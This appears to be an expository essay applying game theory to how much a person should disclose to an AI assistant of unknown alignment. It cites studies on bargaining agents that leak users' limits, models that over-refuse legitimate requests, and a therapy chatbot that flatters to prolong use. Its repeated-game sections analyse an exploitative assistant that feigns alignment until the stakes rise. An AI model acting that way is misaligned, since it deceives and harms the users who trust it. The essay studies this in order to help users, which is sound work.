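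Partial proof can help buyers. Suppose people who value the product at less than 1/2 can prove it, as students can with a student card. The seller charges them 1/4 and everybody else 1/2, so some people who couldn't afford the product now buy it and nobody pays more. If buyers can also prove that they belong to still lower groups, each half as wide as the one above, their average gain rises to 1/6 and the seller's revenue rises from 1/4 to 1/3. These gains aren't guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium in which buyers reveal everything and gain nothing.

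When two sellers with different products compete, all-or-nothing disclosure is enough to lower prices. A buyer who strongly prefers one seller proves her taste only to the other. That seller cuts its price to cost to win her over, so her favourite has to charge less too. In one example, both sellers charge 2 if buyers can't disclose anything. For a buyer three-quarters of the way from the midpoint to her favourite seller, disclosure lowers the total of the price and her loss from an imperfect match from 2.25 to 1.25.

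Ichihashi's model is closest to a recommender system. A seller has several products, learns something about the consumer's taste from the disclosure rule she chose, and recommends one of them. She then sees its value to her and its price. Ichihashi compares a seller that sets the price after seeing her data with one that sets its prices in advance and can't adjust them to her.

As an illustration, suppose there are two products, each worth $20 to a buyer with probability 0.4 and $10 otherwise. If the seller uses her data to set the price, she lets it identify her favourite about 71% of the time. The seller is then still just willing to charge $10, and she gains $5 on average, compared with $4 if she disclosed nothing. If she disclosed everything, the seller would be confident enough to charge $20, and she would gain nothing.

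The consumer is worse off if the seller promises not to use her data to set its price. Since her data can no longer raise her own price, she has no reason to hold any of it back. The seller expects this, knows that its recommendations will be good, and sets a price of $20 for everyone. It earns $12.80 on average instead of $10, and she gains nothing. Ichihashi proves that, whatever the distribution of values, the seller prefers to make this promise and the consumer prefers that it doesn't. He compares the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which each consumer discloses freely and together they raise the price for all.

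Ichihashi and Smolin study a case closer to that of an assistant whose type is unknown. In their model, a seller with private information asks a consumer for data, and the request may reveal the seller's type. They prove that every equilibrium payoff can be obtained from equilibria in which all types ask for the same data. Uncertainty about the seller lowers its profits and the total gains from trade but benefits the consumer, whose scepticism prevents the seller from collecting too much data.

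### How people respond

All of these models assume that people think carefully about the effects of the information they give. Many people apparently do this to some extent with recommendation algorithms. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites a laboratory experiment in which more than half of users consciously adapted their behaviour to a platform. A Facebook user, for example, may skip a post that interests her because she expects a click to bring too many similar ones.

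Cen and colleagues model this as a repeated game. The platform announces its algorithm, the user decides how to respond, and the platform updates its beliefs about her by Bayes' rule. If their interests are close enough, her adaptation can help the platform by conveying wishes it would otherwise miss. But behaviour that she adapts to one algorithm doesn't predict what she would do under another. A platform that uses the data to build a new algorithm can therefore mispredict how users will respond, and even a richer model of its users can lower its payoff.

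They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no reason to adapt in this way and guarantees them an average payoff of at least κ. This is similar to a truthful equilibrium with a minimum standard of service. However, their user knows exactly how the algorithm works, while a human facing an assistant of unknown type does not.

A click or a skipped post isn't cheap talk, because the user gives something up to send the signal. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how much people must give up when their attention doesn't match their interests. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes and useful ones hold her for four. An algorithm that maximizes viewing time will show her the tempting videos unless she turns them down more than 60% of the time. She loses some enjoyment with each refusal, so refusing is worthwhile only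 if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by agreeing with the user, even if this delays her progress.

Recent evidence suggests that people tend to share too readily with chatbots rather than calculate carefully what to disclose. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, though some restricted what they used chatbots for, and some became suspicious when sympathetic language seemed to replace actual help. One student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT about insecurities and fears that would be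 hard to share even with a close friend.

An exploitative assistant can sound as sympathetic as an aligned one, so a sympathetic tone is poor evidence of alignment and shouldn't raise t much. These interviews suggest that people act as though it does. Confiding may also have a benefit that the sorting rule leaves out. The student described typing out worries to feel that somebody was listening, and that benefit doesn't depend on what the assistant does with the information. Interviews like these can't measure how much people hold back, because participants report only what they remember and are willing to mention.

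### Stating a limit to an AI agent

An AI agent that bargains for a person may need to know the highest price she would pay, so that price is a useful test of the sorting rule. Under the rule, this fact has a small positive value when the assistant is aligned. Experiments suggest the value can be negative, even when the agent is instructed to act only in her interest.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. The buyer's agent knew the user's budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the estimated wholesale cost. Its instructions were to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller's agent didn't see the budget. Even so, agents with larger budgets gave in more readily and won smaller discounts on the same products. Some agents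 also agreed to prices that the user couldn't afford. A user of one of these agents would have done better to name a lower limit than her real one. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may bargain better.)

An agent can also reveal the user's limit to the other side. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, gave 13 models a user's private facts and limits, then had another party probe and pressure the models. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for consumers. In one scenario, the agent is selling a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know it. A disloyal agent gives the figure when asked for the lowest acceptable price.

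Nine of the models mostly kept secrets while following the user's legitimate requests. On scenarios Li and Shi wrote after training their own models, these nine leaked a withheld fact in 18% of conversations and a private limit in 9%. Three other models almost never leaked, but they refused so often that they failed legitimate requests in most conversations. Further training and instructions about loyalty moved models along this trade-off, with fewer leaks accompanied by more refusals, and nothing Li and Shi tried eliminated both.

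If a loyal assistant leaks a fact with probability ℓ, and the leak harms the human as much as exploitation would, the extra service falls by ℓ times the extra harm. For the highest price, a leak rate of 9% reduces the extra service from 1 to 1 − 0.09 · 20 = −0.8, so she should withhold the figure even if she fully trusts the assistant's loyalty. The same is true in this example for any leak rate above 5%. Li and Shi's scenarios involve people trying hard to extract the information, so the rate in ordinary conversations may be lower.

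How the other side uses a known limit varies a great deal. Erdogan and colleagues also had agents bargain over a single item, knowing either only whether a deal was possible or both sides' exact limits. When there was time for just one offer and one reply, knowing the exact limits let whichever agent made the offer take nearly all the gains. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer took 68.8% without the exact limits and 97.3% with them, and when the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. With more time to talk, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that knew both limits divided the gains almost equally, while with Grok 4.7 the first mover kept a large advantage. Because each side learned the other's limit at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much a buyer would lose by disclosing hers alone.

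### When the assistant changes hands

In the game, the assistant's type is set at random before the human speaks, but in practice a company can keep her messages for years, and their owner may change in that time. For example, a company that offers AI companions might go bankrupt and sell the service, including its users' private conversations.

A user who confided in the service had to judge a company she knew something about, but her disclosures now belong to a new owner she never considered. The new owner may not misuse them. However, she has already had whatever benefit they brought her, so the change of owner mostly adds to the possible harm.

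In the running example with a trust of 0.95, telling the truth instead of staying silent is worth 1.15 to the human. Suppose a future owner would be exploitative with probability 0.4, and that her disclosure would then cause her a further 15 in harm. A sale would add 6 to her expected harm, so a 19% chance of a sale would cancel almost all of her gain from telling the truth.

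## Repeated dealings with an assistant that may be pretending

Someone who uses the same assistant for years can judge it by its record, but a good record doesn't prove that the assistant is aligned. An assistant with bad aims can serve her well while little is at stake, wait until she trusts it with better information, and then use that information against her.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this kind of pretence in an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may benefit from taking advantage of his reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the model as one in which an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

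In Sobel's model the player with unknown motives speaks, but here that player is the assistant, which listens and acts. It builds its reputation by doing what the human wants, and in return she keeps telling it the truth. A listener who catches an adviser with opposed interests loses nothing by ignoring him from then on, but a human who catches a biased assistant may have to stop telling it what she wants, which can hurt them both.

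### Two rounds with a biased assistant

In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay's main model, the human deals with the same assistant for two or more rounds and decides how to divide the total stakes among the rounds. In each round she has a new preference, 0 or 1 with equal probability. She reports it and the assistant acts. Afterwards she sees what it did, and it learns what she really wanted. Each player's loss in a round is the same squared error as in the single-round model, multiplied by that round's share of the stakes.

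Suppose she has two wedding presents to buy, one for a colleague and a more important one for her sister. For each, she wants either something home-made or a $1,000 present. Her suspicion that the assistant is biased is 0.6, and a biased assistant would want to spend $1,000 more than she wants to, so b = 1. Because her suspicion is above the one-round limit of 1/(2b), or 0.5, she would babble in a single round, with an average loss of 0.85.

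With two rounds, a biased assistant may choose to handle the first present exactly as an aligned one would. If it does anything else, she concludes that it is biased and never changes her mind. In the last round it has no reputation left to protect, so it overspends. She will be honest in that round only if her suspicion has fallen to 0.5 or less.

Her suspicion can fall only if a biased assistant sometimes behaves badly in the first round. If it always behaved well, a good first round would tell her nothing, and she would babble in the last round. The assistant would have held back for no reward. If it always behaved badly, she would face a 60% chance of overspending straight away, and she couldn't be honest in the first round. So it randomizes. If it behaves well with probability x, her suspicion after a good first round is

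0.6x / (0.4 + 0.6x),

which equals 0.5 when x = 2/3.

The assistant is willing to randomize only if behaving well and behaving badly give it the same payoff. Let f be the first round's share of the stakes. If the assistant behaves well, it gives up the overspending it wants on the first present and loses f · b². If it behaves badly, it has to guess what the human wants in the last round and loses (1 − f)/4. When b is 1, these losses are equal at f = 0.2, so 20% of the stakes come in the first round and 80% later.

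The chance of overspending in the first round is then 0.6 · 1/3 = 0.2, which is low enough for her to be honest. Her expected cost over both rounds is

0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · (0.6 + 0.2 · 0.25) = 0.56.

The first product is the loss from overspending on the colleague's present. In the brackets, 0.6 is the loss from a biased assistant's overspending in the last round, and 0.2 · 0.25 is the loss from babbling if the assistant has already revealed its bias.

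Atakan and colleagues prove that when suspicion is above the one-round limit, neither the human nor either type of assistant can do better than this in any equilibrium where the past matters only through the assistant's reputation. The table compares some alternatives, calculated from their formulas.

| Arrangement | Her expected cost |
|---|---|
| 20% of the stakes first, 80% later | 0.56 |
| 10% first, 90% later | At least 0.605 |
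| She learns the assistant's type before reporting anything | 0.75 |
| Half the stakes in each round | At least 0.80 |
| Babbling | 0.85 |

The human trusts the assistant only slightly more after it behaves well in the first round, and she still thinks it is as likely to be biased as not. In the last round, if she wants a $1,000 present for her sister, she expects to lose 0.5 whether she tells the truth or lies, so a little more doubt about the assistant would make her lie.

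### Why the stakes have to grow

If the stakes were the same in both rounds, a biased assistant with b = 1 would overspend in the first round. It would avoid a loss of 1 now and suffer an extra loss of only 1/4 later. The later round has to matter more than four times as much for the future loss to outweigh the present gain.

In general, each round's stakes have to be 4b² times those of the round before, because the temptation to misbehave grows with the square of the bias while the reward for behaving well does not depend on it. The reward is accurate information about the human's preference, which is worth 1/4 per unit of stakes because she is equally likely to want 0 or 1. So the larger the bias might be, the smaller the stakes have to be in the first round.

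| Possible bias b | Growth in stakes | First of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 50% |
| 1 | 4 times | 20% |
| 1.5 | 9 times | 10% |
| 2 | 16 times | 5.9% |

If b is below 0.5, the rule reverses and the stakes should shrink. But the human could be honest with such an assistant even in a single round, however much she suspects it.

More rounds help her. With three rounds and b = 1, the rounds carry about 5%, 19% and 76% of the stakes, and her expected loss falls from 0.56 to 0.533. It stays above 0.525 however many rounds she adds, because the last two rounds always carry at least 15/16 of the stakes.

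With enough rounds, she can be honest even with an assistant she deeply distrusts. In one of Atakan and colleagues' examples, b is 1, there are ten rounds, and she starts out 90% sure that the assistant is biased. A biased assistant always behaves well in the first six rounds, which together carry only 0.4% of the stakes, so she learns nothing from its good behavior and remains 90% sure. In the seventh round it starts to misbehave occasionally, and if it hasn't done so by the tenth, she is only 50% sure that it is biased. She reports honestly throughout, unless it reveals its bias.

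The same pattern results if the assistant proposes the stakes. Both types of assistant propose the same small start, because the human would take any other proposal as a sign of bias. A suggestion to begin with something minor is therefore no evidence of good intentions.

Starting small also helps in other models of uncertain partnerships. Atakan and colleagues cite work by Watson in which two partners, each of whom may be a traitor, can reach lasting cooperation by raising the stakes gradually. They also cite two laboratory studies by Andreoni, Samuelson and others. The first supported the theory that small early stakes lead to better payoffs. In the second, participants set the stakes themselves and started small. Both experiments used versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody reports a preference, so they support gradual stakes more than they support the cheap-talk model.

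### If misconduct is hard to see or punish

In this model, the human always finds out what the assistant did, but a real user may never learn that a product was cheaper elsewhere. Suppose that, in the calculation for b = 1 and a suspicion of 0.6, she notices overspending only half the time. A biased assistant then risks less by misbehaving, so the first round's share has to fall from 20% to about 11%. An apparently clean record is also weaker evidence, so a biased assistant has to misbehave twice as often for such a record to lower her suspicion to 0.5. Her expected cost rises from 0.56 to about 0.62. If she notices less than a third of the time, her suspicion stays above 0.5 after an apparently clean first round, even if a biased assistant would overspend every time.

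An assistant also has less reason to behave well if it can escape a bad reputation by returning under another name. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), a seller's AI agent weighs what it can extract now against the offers that a buyer's agent will accept later. An excessive offer damages the relationship even if the buyer's agent rejects it, because it reveals a willingness to exploit. The seller's agent has reason to restrain itself in more cases when it expects more business from the buyer and has a lasting identity.

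After a single betrayal, the human is supposed to tell the assistant nothing more. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) question threats of this kind in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*. They study an endless relationship between an expert and a decision-maker whose interests conflict in a known way. The decision-maker can threaten to ignore the expert forever after one lie, but carrying out the threat would hurt both of them, so they would rather agree to start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if the two can renegotiate in this way, the decision-maker can't get close to the best payoff that the threat would otherwise secure. In one arrangement that survives renegotiation, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker gives up part of what he could gain by exploiting it.

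In the wedding-present example, a human who had caught her assistant overspending by $1,000 might forgive it if it promised to keep to $200. Atakan and colleagues avoid this problem when b is above 0.5, because their game has a last round. Once she knows about a bias that large, she can't be honest in the last round, so the assistant has no reason to keep a promise in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. They accept that her threat is less convincing when the bias is small. It is also less convincing if neither side knows when the relationship will end.

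### An exploitative assistant

The human in Atakan and colleagues' model would rather not find out whether her assistant is biased. Learning its type before the first round would raise her expected cost from 0.56 to 0.75. If she knew the assistant was biased, she could no longer be honest with it, so it would have to guess what she wanted. It would also overspend in both rounds because it would have no reputation to protect.

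All of this depends on her gaining from an accurate report even when the assistant is biased. If the assistant is exploitative, an accurate report hurts her, so learning the assistant's type becomes valuable. In the running example with a trust of 0.9, reporting honestly in a single round is worth 6 to her. If she knew the assistant's type, she would report honestly to an aligned one and walk away from an exploitative one, which would be worth 0.9 · 10 = 9.

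Now suppose she makes two purchases, with total stakes of 1, reports honestly in both rounds, and leaves after the first if the assistant exploits her. An exploitative assistant can exploit her in the first round and gain 30 per unit of that round's stakes. Or it can serve her properly in the first round, losing 10 per unit because her gain is its loss, and then gain 30 per unit of the second round's stakes by exploiting her. It gains more by waiting when the second round's stakes are more than 4/3 of the first's.

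| First round's share | What an exploitative assistant does first | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Exploits her | 7.5 |
| 43% | Either | 7.7 |
| 20% | Serves her well | 6.8 |
| 5% | Serves her well | 6.2 |

Putting 20% of the stakes in the first round was ideal with a biased assistant and b = 1. An exploitative assistant, however, does better by waiting for the larger second round. Both types therefore serve the human well in the first round, so her trust is still 0.9 when most of the stakes arrive. She would prefer the exploitative assistant to attack in the first round, when it can do little damage, because her average payoff would then be 8.4 instead of 6.8.

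She still does slightly better by putting less than half the stakes first. The best share is 3/7, or about 43%, which makes the exploitative assistant indifferent between exploiting her immediately and waiting. If she starts with less, the assistant waits to exploit her until more is at stake.

Atakan and colleagues mention a 2004 model by Aghion and others in which exposure is also desirable. In it, a principal wants to know whether an agent is willing to cooperate, and the best arrangement may be to hand over control unconditionally and see what the agent does. This works because a bad agent in that model has no reason to build a reputation. An exploitative assistant does have a reason if a large second round follows, so its good conduct in a small first round would not show that it was safe.

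The human's threat to leave is more believable with an exploitative assistant than with a biased one. She and a biased assistant might both gain by making up after a betrayal. An exploitative assistant gains only what she loses, so it can't make an offer that both of them would prefer to her leaving.

### When a good assistant has to prove itself

So far, only the misaligned assistant has considered its reputation. Atakan and colleagues assume that the aligned type always does what seems best for the human in the current round, without looking ahead. They note that their equilibrium survives if the aligned type also plans for the future. But other equilibria may then appear, in which the aligned type deliberately departs from what seems best in the current round to distinguish itself from the misaligned type.

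In one interpretation of Morris's model, an investor asks a financial adviser about a risky asset. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, while a bad one has surplus stock to sell and always wants him to buy more. The adviser's information is imperfect, so even honest advice is sometimes wrong. Bad advisers recommend the asset more often than good ones, so a recommendation to buy lowers the adviser's reputation even if the asset then does well. A good adviser who wants the investor to listen next time may therefore advise against an asset she believes in. Morris proves that if she cares enough about the future, her advice conveys no information.

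He separates three effects of letting the investor learn about the adviser. The bad adviser behaves better for fear of exposure, and the investor can better tell which kind of adviser he has, but the good adviser may distort her advice. Any of the three effects can be the largest. In the wedding example, an aligned assistant has no need to distort its choices, because the human knows what she wanted and can see whether it complied. The risk of distortion is greater when she can't judge the right action herself. For example, an aligned assistant advising her on medical insurance might recommend too little cover to avoid looking like a salesman.

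Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2019), in *Our distrust is very expensive*, found that the need to prove oneself can prevent a relationship from starting. One of their examples is a news website that, whether good or bad, wants a reader to keep coming back. A good website sometimes receives a solid story, sometimes a doubtful one and sometimes nothing, while a bad one never receives anything. Solid stories are always true, doubtful ones are sometimes true, and stories published without any information are always false. The reader gives something up by visiting the site, and she would like it to publish only solid stories.

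If a reader knew that a website was good, the website could wait for solid stories. When she doesn't know, only a true story can prove that it is good. After a long enough wait without one, she is about to give up, so a good website that has only a doubtful story will publish it in case it turns out to be true. She expects this, so she has less reason to stay that long. The website's last chance to prove itself then comes earlier, which leads it to publish doubtful stories sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to her first visit.

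Suppose that each use of a recommendation service costs a customer 1. Each time, a good service has a sound tip with probability 0.2 and a doubtful one with probability 0.4. Sound tips always work out, and doubtful ones work out half the time. She gains 10 from a good outcome and loses 30 from a bad one. If the service passes on only sound tips, she gains 2 − 1 = 1 per use. If it also passes on doubtful tips, she gets 2 − 4 − 1 = −3. There is then a 40% chance of a good outcome, which would prove that the service is good. If its future sound tips are then worth 4 to her in total, that chance is worth 1.6, which doesn't make up for losing 3.

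Deb and colleagues prove that in such cases, where the relationship is worthwhile only if the good type holds back its doubtful information, the relationship never begins, however small the doubt about the type. In the example, the customer would never try the service even if she were 99.9% sure it was good, although she would use it happily if she were certain.

The proof assumes that once the agent has shown itself to be good, both sides behave efficiently. Without that assumption, other equilibria exist in which a good agent does hold back. But in those equilibria the relationship sometimes ends even after the agent has proved itself, which Deb and colleagues consider unrealistic. Bonuses for success don't solve the problem. A longer commitment can solve it, because an agent with a subscription or a fixed contract has less need to prove itself right away.

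The good and bad types in this model have the same aims but differ in competence. A bad website can't produce a true story, whereas an exploitative assistant can serve the human well when that suits its own aims, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an assistant of unknown alignment. The result applies best to assistants whose right answer is often to do nothing, for example to tell a customer that none of the products is worth buying. If a new customer is ready to leave at the first sign that such an assistant is useless, a good assistant has a reason to recommend something anyway.

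### Why assurances are empty

An assistant can't earn the human's trust any sooner by telling her that it is on her side, because every type of assistant would like her to believe this. An aligned one could then serve her better, a biased one could get closer to what it wants, and an exploitative one could take more from her. If one form of words made her more trusting than another, all of them would use it, and she could learn nothing from it about which type she faced. Wolitzky states the general result that cheap talk carries no information if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. In Sobel's theory too, an agent can demonstrate reliability only through its actions.

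*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* finds only babbling, for the same reason. In its model, members of two groups meet and each chooses peace or conflict. Some groups are bad and always choose conflict, while normal ones prefer peace if they feel safe enough. Before they choose, one side can send a free message, such as a promise of peace. A normal sender gains from the other side's restraint because it makes peace possible, and a bad sender gains because it can then attack an unprepared victim.

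Cheap talk can still help in other conflicts. The paper cites Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model of an arms race, in which cheap talk can bring the chance of a race close to zero if very few states are determined to arm. Sincere statements in that model depend on different types of state wanting different responses. An assistant's claim to be aligned doesn't meet that condition, because no type of assistant gains from being distrusted.

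The paper tries to fix this by attaching a small penalty to the reassuring message, lower for senders who have reason to expect peace and highest for bad senders. Only senders who expect peace then send it, so the message becomes informative. According to the paper, the penalties can be arbitrarily small, but that step doesn't work. With tiny penalties, the listener in this equilibrium rarely responds with peace, since otherwise every sender would accept the penalty and send the message. But a sender who expects peace that rarely will prefer conflict, so the listener has no reason to respond with peace at all. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the other senders even when the message is likely to bring a peaceful response.

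The same test shows how much giving an assurance would have to lower an assistant's payoff for the assurance to be credible. In the running example, at a trust of 0.8, the human tells the assistant nothing. If an assurance made her trust it completely, an aligned assistant's payoff would rise from 8 to 10 and an exploitative one's from 15 to 30, before subtracting any loss from giving the assurance. If that loss were the same for both, there would be no case in which only the aligned assistant gave the assurance, because any loss large enough to deter the exploitative one would also deter the aligned one. Giving the assurance must therefore lower an aligned assistant's payoff by less than 2 and an exploitative one's by more than 15.

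A biased assistant is easier to deter. In the wedding example, accurate information is worth 0.25 to either type in a single round, so an assurance that reduced an aligned assistant's payoff by slightly less than that and a biased one's by slightly more would separate them. But the human might regret asking for it. At a suspicion of 0.6, knowing the assistant's type would leave her with an expected loss of 0.75. That is better than the 0.85 from a single round of babbling, but worse than the 0.56 she could get over two rounds by starting small without knowing the type.

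## Distrust that is never tested

A human who starts by telling an assistant a little eventually learns something from how it behaves, but one who never tells it anything worth misusing may learn nothing. Suppose a customer has kept her preferences from a shopping assistant for years because she fears it would exploit them, although it would have served her well. She has seen no evidence against her fear, and she will see none while she keeps withholding her preferences.

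### Beliefs that fit everything she sees

So far, t has been both the human's belief and the correct probability, but from here on the two can differ. Suppose many customers each have their own assistant, and 99% of the assistants are aligned. The correct t is then 0.99, and a customer who believes it is 0.9 is mistaken.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium that allows for such mistakes. Each player's strategy must be a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs must be correct about everything that happens during play. They may be wrong about how others would respond to an action that nobody takes, because people learn how others behave by watching them and never get to see those responses. Players who repeat a self-confirming equilibrium therefore never see anything that contradicts their beliefs.

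The human might also be silent for reasons that involve no mistake.

| Why she says nothing | Is her view of the assistant correct? | What one honest report would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | Yes, it ignores reports | The same generic service |
| Justified distrust | Yes, t really is low | Too great a risk of exploitation |
| Reputation trap | Yes, it has stopped making an effort | Bad service |
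| Untested distrust | No, t is higher than she thinks | Probably better service |

The reputation trap is the easiest of these to confuse with untested distrust, because in both, a bad reputation sustains itself. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) models a long-lived business that decides each period whether to make an effort, which costs it c. A new customer, who can't see this decision, chooses whether to deal with the business. If she does, the business earns 1, and she gains if it made the effort and loses if it didn't. The next customer then learns whether the business made the effort, but if nobody came, she learns this only with probability π. A few businesses always make the effort and a few never do, and occasionally a business of one type replaces one of another.

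Let δ be the weight that the business gives to the next period relative to the present one. Levine proves that if types change rarely enough, a trap exists when

δ > c > δπ/(1 − δ + δπ).

With δ = 0.9 and π = 0.1, a trap exists for any cost between about 0.47 and 0.9. A business with a good reputation keeps making the effort because customers would notice if it stopped, while an otherwise identical business with a bad reputation makes no effort because hardly anyone would notice if it started. Above about 0.50, the trap is the only equilibrium. If news got out half the time even without any customers, the range would shrink to between 0.82 and 0.9.

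A company whose assistant nobody trusts might likewise stop paying for privacy safeguards. A customer who then tried the assistant would find that her distrust was accurate, even though distrust had led the company to drop the safeguards. In Levine's model, the business recovers its good reputation only after a period under an owner who makes the effort regardless of reputation.

### When low trust can confirm itself

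In the running example, an exploitative assistant can hurt the human just by guessing, so a human who considers only the current round avoids the assistant when she believes t is below 0.652. Suppose she believes t is 0.6 when it is really 0.99. Honest reports would give her 9.6 a round on average, but by avoiding the assistant she gets 0 and sees no evidence about t, so her low trust can last forever.

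If she believes that t is 0.8, she uses the assistant and says nothing, and her mistake doesn't last. An aligned assistant gives her generic service and an exploitative one targets a product, so after one round she knows which she has. If it is aligned, she can tell it what she wants from then on. (This does depend on her noticing the attack.)

Low trust can also confirm itself while she uses the assistant every day, if both types treat a silent customer alike. Suppose both give her generic service, worth 8. Telling the truth is worth 40t − 30, so she should disclose her preference only if

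40t − 30 ≥ 8, which means t ≥ 0.95.

This is higher than the earlier threshold of 0.882 because silence now carries no risk. If she believes t is 0.9, she expects 6 from disclosure and 8 from silence, so she stays silent and gets exactly the 8 she expected. If t is actually 0.99, disclosure would bring her 9.6, so she permanently forgoes 1.6 a round. Years of good service don't raise her trust, because she believes an exploitative assistant would have served her just as well.

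### Why an adversary would wait

An exploitative assistant with the payoffs of the running example would not behave like this. Its gain is her loss, so it loses 8 each time it gives her generic service, and it could gain 15 on average by guessing which product she wants. It might still wait if it expected her to disclose her preference soon, since it could then gain 30. But even an assistant that didn't mind delay would wait only if it thought she was at least 53% likely to disclose in each coming round, and it could hardly go on believing that after a few years of silence.

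For the adversary to wait indefinitely, it has to gain something from keeping her as a customer. Suppose it earns a fee g in every round in which it serves her properly, and that she leaves for good once it has attacked. It still gains 30 by exploiting a preference she has disclosed and 15 on average by guessing. If it gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, serving a silent customer is better than guessing when

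g + 0.9 · 15 ≥ 15, which means g ≥ 1.5.

Exploiting a disclosed preference at once is better than putting it off when

30 ≥ g + 0.9 · 30, which means g ≤ 3.

So an assistant that earns between 1.5 and 3 a round serves silent customers properly and exploits those who open up. If it earned less, it would attack silent customers too, and if it earned more, it would never attack anybody. (This assistant no longer fits the strict definition of an exploitative one, because it gains from serving her.)

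The size of the fee matters less if the adversary can do nothing without the information. A blackmailer who knows no secrets loses nothing by being polite, so even a tiny fee will keep him waiting.

Even if every assistant is aligned, the human's belief that an exploitative one would wait is enough to sustain her distrust. She never meets an exploitative assistant, so she never sees one behave differently.

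### Why too much trust is easier to correct

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call a false belief about untried actions a superstition. If a superstition makes a bad policy look good, a government will try the policy and discover the mistake. The mistake can last much longer when a good policy looks bad, because the government doesn't try it.

In one example, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors, except when an occasional government refuses. Whenever one country refuses, investors put all their money into the other. In the data, refusing therefore appears to leave a country with nothing, while granting a monopoly appears to be worth 3.3 on average. If both countries refused, however, investors would stay and each country would get 4. The few refusals make the mistaken belief that refusing always leaves a country with nothing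 look better supported than it is. A customer who hears about other people's disclosures mainly when they end badly is in a similar position.

Psychologists and economists call a related pattern the hot stove effect. People avoid options they think are bad, so they don't find out if they have underrated them. They do find out if they have overrated an option, because they keep choosing it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if people still choose the worse-looking option, but less often. Most people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will underestimate an option's value in this way.

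The effect can trap someone who initially trusts assistants enough to disclose her preferences. Suppose a customer buys from many shops, 99% of which have aligned assistants, and both types of assistant give generic service to silent customers. She starts with an estimate of 0.96 that an assistant is aligned, held as firmly as if she had already dealt with 24 good assistants and one bad one, so she discloses her preferences. If an assistant exploits her within her first 14 purchases, her estimate falls below 0.95 and she stops disclosing. This happens to about 13% of such customers. They stay silent from then on and never learn that they were unlucky, while most of the others go on disclosing and learn that nearly all the assistants are aligned.

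### When a test pays

So far, the human has considered only one round at a time. If she expects to use the assistant again, an honest report has a second benefit, because it can show her whether the assistant is safe to confide in later.

Go back to the case where both types give a silent customer generic service. Suppose an exploitative assistant attacks as soon as she discloses her preference, and she then leaves and gets 0. If the assistant turns out to be aligned, she discloses her preference in every later round and gets 10 each time. She gives each round δ times the weight of the one before, perhaps because δ is the probability that there will be another round. A test is at least as good as permanent silence when

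t · 10/(1 − δ) − (1 − t) · 30 ≥ 8/(1 − δ).

At a trust of 0.9, this becomes 9/(1 − δ) − 3 ≥ 8/(1 − δ), so she should test when δ is at least 2/3. If δ is the chance of another round, a δ of 2/3 means the relationship is expected to last three rounds.

| Her trust | Smallest δ at which a test pays | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.889 | 9 |
| 0.82 | 0.963 | 27 |
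| 0.80 or less | None | None |

She also has no reason to put the test off, because she learns nothing from silence in the meantime.

If her trust is 0.8 or less, a test is not worthwhile however patient she is. After a bad result she loses the generic service as well as the 30, and the service is worth more over a long relationship. A test can be worthwhile at these levels of trust if she can replace the assistant with another that gives silent customers the same service. With a replacement available, she needs to expect about 2.1 rounds at a trust of 0.9, compared with 3 without one, and 19 rounds at a trust of 0.5.

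A human who has been avoiding an assistant altogether has a test that risks a smaller loss. In the original running example, where an uninformed exploitative assistant guesses, she can use it once without saying anything. She loses 15 on average if the assistant is exploitative, but if it is aligned, she gets 8 at once and 10 in every later round. With δ = 0.9, testing is better than staying away whenever t is above 0.133, compared with 0.652 if she considers only the current round. So this first kind of untested distrust persists mainly among people who are very suspicious or don't expect to need the assistant again.

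These thresholds are calculated from the running example, but they agree with the general theory. Fudenberg and Levine explain that impatient players can stay mistaken indefinitely about the consequences of an action they haven't tried, while very patient players experiment enough to correct such mistakes. But even they can hold on to false beliefs about events two or more steps away from normal play. The fear that an assistant would behave well at first and turn on her later may be hard to dispel for a similar reason.

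### An adversary that passes the test

A single disclosure reveals the assistant's type only if an exploitative assistant takes its first opportunity. Suppose it lets the first one pass with probability x. By Bayes' rule, good service then raises her trust from 0.9 to

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1x).

If a misaligned assistant waits half the time, her trust rises to 0.947, just short of the 0.95 she needs to disclose without thinking about later rounds. If it takes only one opportunity in ten, she needs eight good rounds to get past 0.95, and if it always waits, she learns nothing.

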